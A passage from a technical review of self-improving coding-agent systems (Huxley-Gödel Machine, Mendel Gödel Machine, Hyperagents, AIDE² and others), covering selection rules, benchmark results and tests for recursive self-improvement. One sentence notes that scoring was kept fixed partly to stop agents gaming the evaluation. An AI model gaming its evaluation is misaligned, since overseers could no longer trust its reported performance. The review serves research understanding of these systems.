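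The quantity that Wang and colleagues would like to know is how good the best agent in a clade will be when the search ends. They call this clade metaproductivity, or CMP:

CMP(T, a) = E[ the highest U(a′) among all a′ in the clade of a at the end of the search ]

T is the current archive, a is the agent under consideration, and U(a′) is the share of tasks that agent a′ solves. The expected value, E, averages over the ways the rest of the search might go. Since nobody can observe the future clade, the Huxley-Gödel Machine uses the present one:

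estimated CMP(a) = successes in the clade / (successes + failures in the clade)

Suppose two agents have each attempted 20 tasks and have two children, which have also attempted 20 tasks each:

| Agent | Own results | Children's results | Clade | Estimated CMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 of 20 (60%) | 6 of 20 and 6 of 20 | 24 of 60 | 40% |
| B | 9 of 20 (45%) | 11 of 20 and 11 of 20 | 31 of 60 | 52% |

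If the choice depended only on these scores, SICA would continue from A, although both attempts to improve A have made it much worse. The Huxley-Gödel Machine favours B. The Darwin Gödel Machine's formula would be about twice as likely to pick A as B, but B's children would have a full novelty bonus. It would pick one of them about two-thirds of the time, continuing the better lineage without picking B itself.

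Until an agent has children, its clade contains only itself, so the estimate is its own success rate. The new rule can therefore differ from the old one only after the search has tried modifying an agent at least once.

### How the search works

The Huxley-Gödel Machine doesn't simply take the agent with the highest estimate, because an estimate from a few tasks may be wrong. It uses Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 for choosing between options with uncertain payoffs. For each agent, it draws a random number from a distribution of plausible success rates and picks the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is

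Beta( τ(1 + successes), τ(1 + failures) )

A beta distribution covers values between 0 and 1. Here it is centred close to the observed success rate and narrows as results accumulate. With τ = 1, B's draw in the example would beat A's about nine times in ten. B's children would often beat B, because their estimates are slightly higher and, with only 20 results each, their draws vary more.

The factor τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget. It starts at 1, reaches 2 when half the budget is left and 10 when a tenth is left. A larger τ narrows every distribution, so the search explores more widely early on and later concentrates on the agents with the best estimates.

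SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine test each new agent straight away on a batch of tasks. An agent that fails nine in a row may go on using up tests while a more promising one waits. The Huxley-Gödel Machine treats creating an agent and testing one as separate actions:

1. If the archive contains no more than N^0.6 agents, where N is the number of tests so far, it creates a new one. It draws the parent by Thompson sampling on the results of whole clades.
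2. Otherwise, it tests an existing agent on one more task. It draws this agent by Thompson sampling on the agent's own results.
3. After a test, it adds the result to the agent's record and to the clade of every ancestor.

The rule allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and about 55 after 800, which is roughly 15 tests per agent by that point. An untested agent's draw averages one half, and most agents solve far less than half the tasks on Polyglot, so a new agent there will usually get its first test soon.

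At the end, the search scores each agent by a low percentile of its beta distribution, which gives a pessimistic estimate of its success rate, and returns the agent with the highest score. An agent that solved 40 of 60 tasks would score higher than one that solved two of two.

Separating the actions also lets each processor start a new job as soon as it finishes the last one. Wang and colleagues noticed that this biases the early results, because easy tasks finish sooner. Many agents seemed to succeed on their first ten tasks, and then their success rates fell quickly.

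### The theorem about the Gödel machine

Wang and colleagues also prove that a program with access to the true CMP could carry out the decisions of a Gödel machine. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- Only the final agent's performance matters, and there is no reward before the end.
- An agent's expected result on a task doesn't depend on when it attempts the task or on what happened before.
- Proofs use none of the budget, and the machine has full knowledge of the utility function.
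- The budget is finite and known, and each self-modification costs exactly one unit.

In this setting, the machine chooses only between a parent and its new child when deciding which agent to modify next, and it cannot return to an agent it has abandoned. The final agent must therefore come from the clade of the agent it chooses, so each agent's CMP is exactly the expected final performance after choosing that agent. The machine accepts the child if the child's CMP is higher and otherwise keeps the parent, which is the same decision a Gödel machine would reach by proof.

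Wang and colleagues call the proof a simple observation, and the result does depend mostly on its assumptions. They assume that proofs use no resources, which removes the resource demand that makes Schmidhuber's machine impractical. They also assume that the program is given the answer that the machine would have to prove.

The practical estimate differs from the true CMP in three main ways. It describes existing descendants, not future ones. It is an average, while CMP concerns the single best agent, so one excellent descendant among many failures would give a low estimate. (Testing good agents more often reduces this problem, because they then count for more in the average.) It also comes from a limited number of noisy tests, while the theorem assumes complete knowledge. The theorem does not cover how well a search performs when its estimate is only roughly right, so the case for the Huxley-Gödel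 Machine depends on experiments.

### Results on equal budgets

Wang and colleagues ran the SICA and Darwin Gödel Machine experiments described earlier as baselines for their own system. All three systems used the same models, the same starting agent and a limit of 800 tests.

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks (%) | CPU-hours | Polyglot (%) | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0 | – | 20.3 | – |
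| SICA | 50.0 | did not finish | 25.4 | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3 | 1,231 | 27.1 | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7 | 517 | 30.5 | 347 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine came first on both benchmarks, but it led by only two tasks on SWE-bench. Its lead on Polyglot was also two, if those scores cover 59 exercises. Wang and colleagues report one result per system, and differences this small could easily be luck.

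The saving in time is much larger. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used less than half of the Darwin Gödel Machine's CPU-hours on SWE-bench and about a seventh on Polyglot, though some of this saving comes from keeping the processors busy, which would speed up any selection rule. The budgets also weren't entirely equal, because the limit on tests doesn't include the calls to the larger model needed to create each agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine's 800 tests cover only about 13 agents, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine can create about 55.

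### What "human-level" means here

The title of the paper describes "human-level coding agent development". The comparison is with agents that people designed, not with human programmers.

For this test, Wang and colleagues ran a longer search of 8,000 evaluations on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, which raised the score with GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. They then tested the resulting agent on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 GitHub issues, 93 of which are also in SWE-bench Verified. The fairest figures are for the other 207, which the search had not included. With GPT-5 mini, the starting agent solved 34.8% of these and the evolved agent solved 40.1%. SWE-agent, the leading human-designed system with officially checked results, solved 39.6%, one task fewer than the evolved agent.

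With GPT-5, it solved 48.8%, compared with 48.3% for SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, the best checked entry on the leaderboard in September 2025. The difference is again one task, and the two agents used different models. The claim to have matched a good human design is reasonable for these tasks. The gain of 11 tasks over the starting agent is a clearer measure of how much the search contributed.

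### Other tests of the selection rule

*Beneath the Surface*, by a different team (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested directly whether the highest-scoring agent is the best parent. The team formed four groups of four agents, all running on GPT-5.4. Two groups worked on simulated banking enquiries and two on command-line tasks. The researchers used the same procedure to create three modified children from each agent, then compared each parent with its children's average on separate test tasks. The highest-scoring parent did not have the largest average improvement in any of the four groups.

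They also checked how often three existing score-based selection rules would have chosen the parent that improved most. Random choice would succeed 25% of the time. The rules did better than that on the command-line tasks, averaging 59.5% and 55.7%, but worse on the banking tasks, averaging 17.5% and 8.8%.

These results are weaker evidence against always choosing the top scorer than they seem. A high-scoring parent has less room to improve, and if its score was partly luck, its children will look worse by comparison. A parent scoring 30% whose child scores 40% shows a larger gain than a parent scoring 50% whose child scores 55%, but the second child is the better agent. The experiment also covers only one generation, while clade metaproductivity concerns all of an agent's future descendants.

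In the twelve-run experiment described earlier, Darzi and colleagues also compared the final agents' scores under different selection rules, using the same number of tests for each rule. The "parent's score" rule ranks proposed edits only by how well the parent did, and the "clade" rule is a simplified form of the Huxley-Gödel Machine's rule. HumanEval+ is a set of short Python exercises.

| Benchmark and model | Starting agent (%) | Parent's score (%) | Clade (%) | Prediction from the edit (%) |
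|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.4 | 60.4 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Polyglot, GPT-4o | 22.0 | 23.0 | 25.7 | 28.4 |
| HumanEval+, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.3 | 85.3 | 86.5 | 86.6 |
| HumanEval+, GPT-4o | 81.2 | 84.2 | 85.1 | 87.0 |

The clade rule beat the parent's-score method in all four cases, by 0.9 to 3.6 points. This is better evidence than the original single runs, but the clade rule's advantage may come from trying more agents. Although both methods had the same test budget, the parent's-score method spent about two-thirds of its tests on 96 trial edits to fit its formula, which left enough to try only 24 new agents in the search. The clade rule tried 144 on Polyglot and 176 on HumanEval+. Predicting from the content of the edit did best in every case, even with the smaller search, although its lead over the clade rule was tiny in one.

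A selection rule can also use a model's evaluation of the code. In *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026), a judge model compares the full code of a new agent with that of up to ten strong ones and picks the better of each pair. The system, SIFT, turns these results into a ranking. It draws parents using this ranking, their rank by test score, and a penalty for agents it has already chosen often. An agent can become a parent before its tests finish.

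On Polyglot with o3-mini, SIFT reached 35.1% with GPT-5.4 as the judge and 29.8% without a judge. Three further runs with o3-mini ended between 32.0% and 35.6%. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5.4 is much stronger than the model solving the tasks. They also report that SIFT narrowly beat the Huxley-Gödel Machine, 31.1% to 30.5%, with the same small Qwen model. But the 30.5% matches the figure in Wang and colleagues' paper, which seems to cover 59 exercises, while SIFT's 31.1% covers all 225.

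In Fu and colleagues' test on command-line tasks, the top-scoring agent wasn't the best one at the time, even leaving aside its potential as a parent. It solved 19 of 50 tasks during the search, and the judge's favourite solved 18. The researchers then ran both agents three times on the full set of 89 tasks. The judge's favourite averaged 36.7%, while the top scorer averaged 28.1%, slightly below the starting agent's 29.2%. The judge had detected from the code that the top scorer's main new feature was switched off by default.

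Two other systems change the rule for choosing parents. Weng and colleagues choose a group of parents together, using their scores and how much they differ from their nearest neighbours in the archive. The Darwin Gödel Machine's novelty bonus does not measure this difference. In Zhou's system, the language model picks an earlier version, explains the choice and states what result would prove it wrong.

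### Changing what the parent learns from

The Mendel Gödel Machine of August 2026 keeps the Huxley-Gödel Machine's rule for choosing parents and changes the evidence that guides the modification. In the earlier systems, each change usually starts from one failure on one task. Liu and colleagues argue that a single failure has many possible causes, and that comparisons can narrow them down. Their system adds two kinds:

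- **One agent on two tasks.** If the agent makes the same mistake on both, the fault is more likely to be in its scaffold than in the details of one task.
- **Two agents from different lineages on one task.** If one succeeds where the other fails, the failing agent reads both logs and adapts what worked to its own code. It doesn't copy the other agent's files.

The system favours giving an agent tasks that some other agent has failed. Different lineages therefore attempt more tasks in common, so they can be compared without extra tests.

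Liu and colleagues gave the Mendel and Huxley-Gödel Machines the same model, the same starting agent, 200 tests and 24 modifications. On the 60 SWE-bench tasks, the score rose from 68.3% to 78.3% with the Mendel Gödel Machine and to 73.3% with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a difference of three tasks. On the smaller Polyglot set, it rose from 50.8% to 93.2% with Mendel and 77.9% with Huxley. Both searches took about the same time. The agents developed on Polyglot were also tested on part of SWE-bench Pro, which neither search had used. The starting agent solved 16.7% of those tasks, the Mendel agent 26.7% and the Huxley agent 13.3%.

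The Polyglot lead is large, and the budgets were more closely matched than in most of these comparisons. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could afford few repeated runs, and one of their ablations suggests that results vary a good deal. Without comparisons between lineages, the Mendel Gödel Machine could still compare one agent's work on two tasks, but it scored 74.6% on Polyglot, below the Huxley-Gödel Machine. Either comparing one agent's work on two tasks doesn't help by itself, or single runs can differ by several points.

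Some of the Huxley-Gödel Machine's developers have since tried a search that uses no scores and never tests an agent on a coding task. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026), one parent produces several children, each with a different improvement. A model reads the children's code, selects improvements that fit together, and writes them into a single new agent, which becomes the next parent if it passes basic checks that it runs.

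On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, this method raised the score from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% but took 8.8 times as long, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 88.3% but took 3.2 times as long. The three results are within two tasks of one another, so in this experiment, choosing parents by their test results added little or nothing to the final score. The basic checks mattered far more. Performance collapsed when the researchers removed the check on the children.

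## Can the procedure that proposes improvements also be improved?

The Darwin Gödel Machine depends on Zhang and colleagues' assumption that an agent that is better at coding is also better at modifying itself. This is reasonable when the benchmark consists of coding tasks, since a better editing tool helps the agent both solve those tasks and change its own code.

*Hyperagents* (March 2026, revised in November) gives poetry as an example of a task for which it would be wrong to assume that higher-scoring agents are better at modifying themselves. If the benchmark scored poems instead of programs, adding advice about metre to an agent's prompt might raise its score, but it wouldn't help the agent find a bug in its own code. The agents that wrote the best poems would become parents without being any better at modifying themselves than the first agent was.

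The fixed diagnosis step has a similar problem. Its prompt relies on a GitHub issue and hidden tests, which a task like writing a poem doesn't have, so someone would have to rewrite the prompt for each new kind of task. The position paper *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (2025) argues that self-improvement procedures across the field are often rigid and fail to generalize to other kinds of task.

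### One program with two agents

Jenny Zhang, who co-led the Darwin Gödel Machine work, also led *Hyperagents*, which extends it. Each member of the archive is a "hyperagent", a single program containing a task agent, which solves the tasks, and a meta agent, which edits the whole program, including its own code. Only the task agent receives a score, so improvements to the meta agent show up later, in the scores of the task agents it produces.

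Both agents start out simple. The task agent shows the task to a language model and asks for an answer in a set format. The meta agent has a Bash tool and a file editor. The editor already has `str_replace`, line ranges and an undo command, which the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents had to add themselves.

Each iteration has four steps:

1. The system draws a parent from the archive. The formula is close to the Darwin Gödel Machine's, but its S-shaped curve is centred on the average of the three best scores, so it moves up as the archive improves.
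2. The parent's meta agent receives the location of its own code, the location of earlier evaluation results, and the number of iterations left. It decides what to change and edits a copy of the program.
3. The child's task agent attempts a few tasks, and the full set if it does well enough.
4. The child enters the archive if it runs.

The paper keeps the novelty bonus of 1/(1 + n) for an agent with n working children. *Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, 2026), which builds on the released code, describes a much milder penalty, exp(−(n/8)³). An agent with four working children keeps 88% of its weight under this penalty, compared with 20% under the original rule.

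The meta agent's first prompt to its language model, as printed in the paper, is a single sentence, "Modify any part of the codebase at" followed by the location. The prompt doesn't include the evaluation results or the number of iterations left, although the meta agent has received both.

### Coding, paper review and robots

The researchers ran each experiment five times and report the median score, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval. With only five runs, this interval is roughly the range from the worst score to the best, and it matches that range exactly in the one experiment where the paper lists every run.

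On Polyglot, Hyperagents used the same models and number of iterations (80) as the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its score rose from 0.140 to 0.340 (interval 0.300–0.380) on the 50 search exercises and from 0.084 to 0.267 (0.231–0.280) on the full benchmark. The Darwin Gödel Machine had reached 0.307. Hyperagents therefore did about as well without instructions written for coding, but its editable meta agent gave no clear advantage.

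Two other groups have since run the method on Polyglot, with newer Claude models making the changes and o3-mini still solving the exercises. Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *MetaShare*, report a score of 0.28 on the full benchmark for their own version, close to the original result. Xie and colleagues tested only on exercises not used in the search and found a smaller improvement. Their starting agent solved 27 of 166 exercises, and the median gain was nine. Their runs lasted 40 iterations, half as many as the original.

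The other main experiment combined two tasks in one search of 100 iterations. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes a reward function, the code that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour while the robot learns by trial and error. During the search, the robot had to walk forward. The final test used new papers, and the agent had to write a new reward function that would get the robot's torso as high as possible.

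The table gives the test scores. In the customized Darwin Gödel Machine, the researchers rewrote the diagnosis prompt by hand to suit these tasks.

| System | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Customized Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
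| Hyperagents, fixed meta agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Solution designed by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The first task agent scored zero in paper review because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so they all counted as wrong. The score is not evidence that the model, GPT-4o, was unable to judge papers. Guessing would score about one half, since an agent that accepted 99% of the papers had an accuracy of 49%. The improvement in actual judgement is therefore nearer to 0.2 than to 0.7.

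Beating the original Darwin Gödel Machine is also a weak result, because its diagnosis prompt was written for coding and the researchers expected it to fail here. The customized version is a better comparison. Hyperagents had the higher median on both tasks, but neither difference is statistically significant. With five runs each, the test can detect a difference only if one system wins almost every pairing, so the two may still differ in performance. The customized version does show that a fixed diagnosis step can work outside coding once someone has adapted it to the task, and the clearest benefit of Hyperagents is that it doesn't need anyone to do this.

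The robots did behave differently. The default reward function is based directly on height, so the robot learns to stand as tall as it can, which scores 0.348. The customized Darwin Gödel Machine often got stuck at the same solution. Hyperagents almost always wrote reward functions that made the robot jump, even though the search had only involved walking.

With a fixed meta agent, the system did significantly worse on both tasks. The researchers conclude that some of the gains come from improvements to the meta agent. This is probably right, but the improvement may have been very basic. The fixed meta agent used the one-sentence prompt for all 100 iterations. That prompt didn't include the location of the results, so the model may never have learned that the answers were in the wrong format. Xie and colleagues include the location in their starting prompt. A baseline with that one addition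 would have shown how much of the gap a person could close with a single sentence.

### Measuring the meta agent by itself

A high score can come from a good task agent or from a good meta agent that produced it. To measure the second, the researchers define "improvement@k", or imp@k:

imp@k = test score of the best of k new task agents − test score of the starting task agent

A single, unchanging meta agent creates all k new agents, starting from a given task agent and then building on its descendants. If the starting agent scores 0.20 and the best of 50 new agents scores 0.35, imp@50 is 0.15. The best agent is the one that scores highest on validation tasks, but imp@k uses its score on separate test tasks, so a lucky validation result doesn't inflate the measure.

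The measure treats a gain from 0.0 to 0.1 as equal to one from 0.7 to 0.8, though the second is usually harder to achieve. It also counts the agents created and ignores the resources used, and an evolved meta agent may make many more model calls per agent. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) notes more generally that runs with the same number of generations can use different amounts of resources. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says that evidence of long-term benefit requires repeated tests of later agents and a full account of the resources used.

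The researchers used imp@50 to test whether a meta agent that had developed on tasks involving papers and robots could help with a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The grader receives the problem, a proposed solution, reference solutions and marking guidelines, and must give the same mark as a human expert. The possible marks are 0, 1, 6 and 7.

They took one hyperagent from each of the five earlier runs, choosing it by how much its descendants had improved on it and giving less weight to later generations. The Huxley-Gödel Machine similarly scores an agent by its clade. They then transferred the whole hyperagent, only its task agent, or only its meta agent, and filled in any missing part from the starting hyperagent.

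| Transferred part | imp@50 in each of the five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.000 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.630 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent. Its worst run scored 0.55, compared with 0.13 for the best run with neither part transferred. Agents from the customized Darwin Gödel Machine, tested in a similar way, had a median imp@50 of zero. These results are the strongest evidence in the paper that the procedure for proposing improvements had itself improved, and that the improvement wasn't specific to papers or robots.

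The size of the improvement is less clear. The initial grader scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so a meta agent that could find and fix this would gain a lot at once. One evolved grader's instructions include an estimate that about 35% of the solutions deserve full marks. If that is right, a grader that gave every solution full marks (7) would already score about 0.35. The transferred meta agents may have done well largely because they had learned to look at the evaluation results. That is a real improvement in how they work, but a person could have supplied it at the start.

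Two further experiments suggest a smaller advantage. In the first, the meta agents kept modifying themselves for 200 iterations. The median score was 0.640 (0.550–0.720) for runs that started from the transferred hyperagents and 0.610 (0.510–0.680) for runs that started from the original agent. The difference is not significant, so the untrained system had nearly caught up. In the second, a transferred meta agent began with ProofAutoGrader, a working grader designed by people. The score rose from 0.670 to 0.700 on the 100 test solutions and from 0.561 to 0.601 on the whole benchmark, which includes the solutions used in the search. The new grader was better at recognizing partly correct and almost correct solutions, but it gave full marks to fewer of the correct ones.

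*SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used six games to test how far the gains carry over. After a search on one game, Hyperagents improved in five of six cases on new instances of that game, in five of six on harder instances, and in only two of six on a different game that called for the same kind of ability. These tests measure the whole evolved agent, so they don't contradict the transfer result for meta agents. Some are also very small, because two of the games have only five evaluation tasks each.

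### What the meta agents changed

The meta agents built tools for improvement without being asked to. One began scanning recent evaluation files and adding a success rate and error messages to its own prompt. Another added a performance tracker that stored every generation's score and compared recent averages with older ones. A third change added a check for one-sided answers, which flagged an agent that accepted 99% of papers. After the correction, accuracy rose from 49% to 63%.

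The meta agents also built a memory that later generations could read. In one run, they recorded that generation 55's paper reviewer was accurate but too harsh, generation 64's was better balanced, and generation 66's was far too lenient, accepting 94% of papers with an accuracy of 52%. They next planned to combine the strengths of generations 55 and 64. Earlier in the same run, they had given up on telling the reviewer to be "rigorous". They concluded, "use structured processes, not attitude instructions", and then required the reviewer to list weaknesses before making a decision.

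Some of these lessons may reflect noise. The memory records generation 55, at 63%, as more accurate than generation 64, at 61%. Each score comes from 100 papers, so its standard error is about five points. The fall to 52% is better evidence, especially alongside such a high acceptance rate.

Another change adapted the meta agent's plans to the number of iterations left. It recommended fundamental changes while more than five remained, then refinements, and finally only cautious fixes. In a run of 100 iterations, the advice would be the same for about the first 95, although the researchers present this as strategic planning.

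Based on their reading of the code, the researchers attribute the successful transfer to memory and performance tracking. They did not remove either feature to see whether imp@50 fell, so the ablation shows that the meta agent mattered but not which part of it mattered.

Other groups have improved the procedure further by adding new parts. Bhutani and colleagues point out that a hyperagent's memory of failures stays within its own lineage, so other branches can repeat the same mistakes. Their system keeps a shared record of each change and whether it raised or lowered the score. It reached 0.34 on Polyglot, compared with 0.28 for their version of Hyperagents, though it also generated several proposals at once. Xie and colleagues added an editable program that predicts how a change will affect each task before the system tests it. If the predicted score is below the parent's, the meta agent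 can revise the change once. The median gain on new Polyglot exercises rose from 5.4 to 13.3 percentage points. Both results suggest that the meta agents had not, by themselves, found the best way to improve.

### Letting agents choose the parents

In a preliminary experiment, the researchers replaced the fixed formula for choosing parents with random choice and let the hyperagents rewrite the selection method. They again used the paper and robot tasks, ran each version five times, and averaged the two test scores.

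| Rule for choosing parents | Average test score |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.428 (0.407–0.432) |
| Editable, starting from random | 0.491 (0.387–0.512) |
| Written by people | 0.532 (0.384–0.586) |

None of the differences is significant. Choosing parents at random still reached about four-fifths of the best median, so the method of choosing parents may matter less here than the ability to edit the meta agent.

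Within a few iterations of every run, the agents replaced random choice with a version of "upper confidence bound" selection, a standard method from 2002. Their version adds a bonus to the scores of agents with few children. Later versions also rewarded variety and explored more when progress slowed. The researchers think these rules became too complicated and sensitive to work reliably. The setup may have another weakness. The newest agent in the archive always supplies the rule, even if that agent is poor, so a bad rule can end up controlling the search.

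### What each system can edit

The hyperagents cannot change the tasks, the scoring or the language model, even in the preliminary experiment. The researchers kept these parts fixed for safety, to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation, and to keep runs comparable. Later systems set different limits. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, described in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, develops the evaluators along with the agents. In *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a task agent writes optimization algorithms, while a "hyper agent" edits the instructions that both agents follow.

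The table compares the four main systems. "Editable" means that the system can change the part during a run.

| Part | Meta Agent Search | Gödel Agent | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code that solves the tasks | Editable | Editable | Editable | Editable |
| Code that carries out changes | Fixed | Editable | Editable (same agent) | Editable |
| Step that decides what to change | Fixed | Editable | Fixed | Editable |
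| Choice of parent | None; the designer sees the whole archive | None; continues from the current program | Fixed | Fixed, except in the preliminary experiment |
| Rule for entering the archive | Fixed | No archive | Fixed | Fixed |
| Choice of language model | Fixed | Editable only in the unrestricted version | Editable in principle; unchanged in the two best agents | Fixed |
| Model weights | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
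| Tasks and scoring | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |

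## Do these results amount to recursive self-improvement?

A hyperagent can rewrite the code that proposes its improvements, but the rewriting may not make that code any better. "Recursive self-improvement" usually means that improvements help to produce further improvements, as in Good's intelligence explosion, though researchers often use it for less. A July 2026 survey of 1,250 papers, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, objects that the field's vocabulary mixes up very different ambitions. Whether these systems qualify depends on which of three claims one has in mind:

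- **Task gain:** the final agent does its tasks better than the first one did.
- **Improver gain:** a later agent is better than an earlier one at producing improved agents.
- **Acceleration:** each round of improvement makes the next one larger or faster.

A September survey, also titled *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, uses similar criteria: task gains, capabilities the system retains, and better procedures for making updates. It concludes that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce later ones, but that existing studies do not establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

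### How to test each claim

Researchers can establish a task gain by comparing the first and final agents, on equal budgets, using tasks that nobody used to choose between agents. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving and found that 60% tested on tasks that played no part in selection. An AI assistant did most of the classifying, and it was too lenient. In a random sample that people classified, the share was 45%, though that sample contained only 22 of these studies. Just 22% of the 90 had run the whole search at least twice and tested the results, so for most of these systems, any gain could have come from one lucky run.

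An improver gain requires a swap test. An earlier and a later improver each start from the same agent and spend the same budget, and researchers then compare the agents they produce. Let g(s, I) be the expected gain on separate test tasks when improver I works on starting agent s. The claim is that

g(s, later improver) > g(s, earlier improver)

with the same s on both sides. An ordinary run can't show this, because the agent and the improver change together. Chen and colleagues give the example of two agents, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver would raise A's score by 0.1 and B's by 0.8, perhaps because B needs only one small repair. If the earlier improver happened to work on A and the later one on B, the later one would look far better, although the two are equally good. The opposite mistake is also possible. As an agent approaches a perfect score, its gains shrink even if the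 improver is getting better.

To show acceleration, researchers would have to repeat the swap test over many rounds and find that the improver's advantage kept growing after accounting for the total cost, since a rising benchmark score is not enough evidence.

Of the 90 studies, 26 claim that their improver got better. Most of these report some related comparison, but only four ran a swap test with matched budgets. In one of the four, MetaRSI, which works on data and training pipelines, the original improver added 4.9 points to one copy of a system and the updated improver added 7.2 points to another copy. STOP, also among the four, had mixed results.

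### Where each system stands

The table sorts the systems by these tests. It includes AIDE², which Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues built to rewrite the code of an agent that does machine-learning research (*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, 2026).

| System | Task gain | Improver gain | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | Yes, with GPT-4 | Yes with GPT-4, no with GPT-3.5 | Not tested |
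| Meta Agent Search | Yes, mainly in reading and mathematics | None; the designer is fixed | Not tested |
| Gödel Agent | Yes, most clearly in mathematics | Not isolated | Not tested |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes | Likely, but no swap test | Not tested |
| Huxley- and Mendel Gödel Machines | Yes | Not isolated | Not tested |
| Hyperagents | Yes | Yes, on one new task | Not shown |
| AIDE² | Yes | Inconclusive | Not tested |

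The Darwin Gödel Machine outperformed a version in which the first agent made every change. This is good evidence that letting the modifier change helps over a whole run, but it isn't a swap test, because the two searches soon have different agents to modify. The evidence for Gödel Agent is weaker, since Yin and colleagues compared it only with a different method, Meta Agent Search, at a different cost.

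Chen and colleagues, whose review stopped in mid-October 2026, did not count *Hyperagents* as a swap test because its transfer experiment moved the task agent along with the meta agent. The November revision of *Hyperagents* added a version of the experiment that transfers only the meta agent, starts from the original task agent and allows the same 50 iterations. This is very close to a swap test. The transferred meta agent won easily, though its main advantage may have come from checking the evaluation results.

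Hyperagents states that its results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement" because the tasks, the language models and the evaluation rules all stayed fixed, as did the method for choosing parents in the main experiments. In its test of whether improvements compound, the head start from earlier runs made no significant difference after 200 iterations. Even a clear advantage would have shown only that the head start was useful, not that the rate of improvement was rising.

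AIDE² ran for eight days and accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites. On four benchmarks not used in the search, the final agent matched or beat a research agent that people at the company Weco AI had developed over two years. This is a solid task gain, but the human-built agent wrote all the rewrites, so the main run resembles Meta Agent Search more than Gödel Agent.

Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran a separate "ignition test", in which either the agent from step 47 or the human-built agent wrote the rewrites. Both started from the same code and had three runs of 50 steps each. The average final scores were 0.780 for the step-47 agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The step-47 agent came close to its final score after about 20 steps, and the human-built agent after about 40. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because three runs per agent are too few, but they could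 not afford more.

Where studies report gains round by round, the gains tend to shrink. *The Trinity* (2026) followed a system through four rounds with the same underlying model. The first round brought the largest gain, and the other three together added 9.4 points on the benchmarks used for improvement and 6.4 on new ones. As the swap test shows, we can't tell from this pattern whether the improver itself got better or worse.

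### The limit of frozen weights

The gains probably shrink partly because the language model stays the same. Suppose a model solves a certain task in 20% of its attempts. A scaffold that allows five independent attempts and can recognize a correct solution will succeed 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% of the time. But if the model has no chance of solving the task, all five attempts will fail. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* notes in its review of scaffold experiments that an agent may succeed more reliably on tasks already within reach without solving a wider range of tasks. The same frozen model usually writes the changes to the scaffold, so its weaknesses also limit those changes.

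The limit isn't absolute, because a scaffold can give a model abilities that its weights lack. Gödel Agent's search program for the Game of 24 solved every puzzle, including those the model could not solve by reasoning. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) proves a formal limit as well: a system with fixed resources can't go beyond what is computable from those resources, however it revises its improver. This limit is too loose to matter here, because the theorem allows unlimited time and memory, and Lu notes that it sets no ceiling on practical improvement.

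Shen, Burkhardt and colleagues (2026) observe in *who evaluates the evaluator* that self-improving systems typically progress for a while and then plateau. They attribute the height of the plateau to both how good the system is and how well it measures improvement. A stronger model would therefore remove only one of these limits.

The obvious alternative to freezing the weights is to train the model as well. Ren and colleagues describe this as a slower but more stable way to consolidate what a system has learned. But training doesn't guarantee a better agent. Chen and colleagues discuss MASS, in which one model solves the tasks, evaluates the results and proposes the improvements. The updated model did better than the original in a swap test, and judge models rated its work more highly. Yet its scores fell on two benchmarks scored by running code, from 37.5 to 35.2 and from 62.6 to 61.1.

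### Do stronger models make scaffolds unnecessary?

Many scaffold features, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine's `str_replace` command and its retries after empty solutions, compensate for a model's mistakes. If the next model avoids these mistakes on its own, the features and the expensive search that found them lose much of their value.

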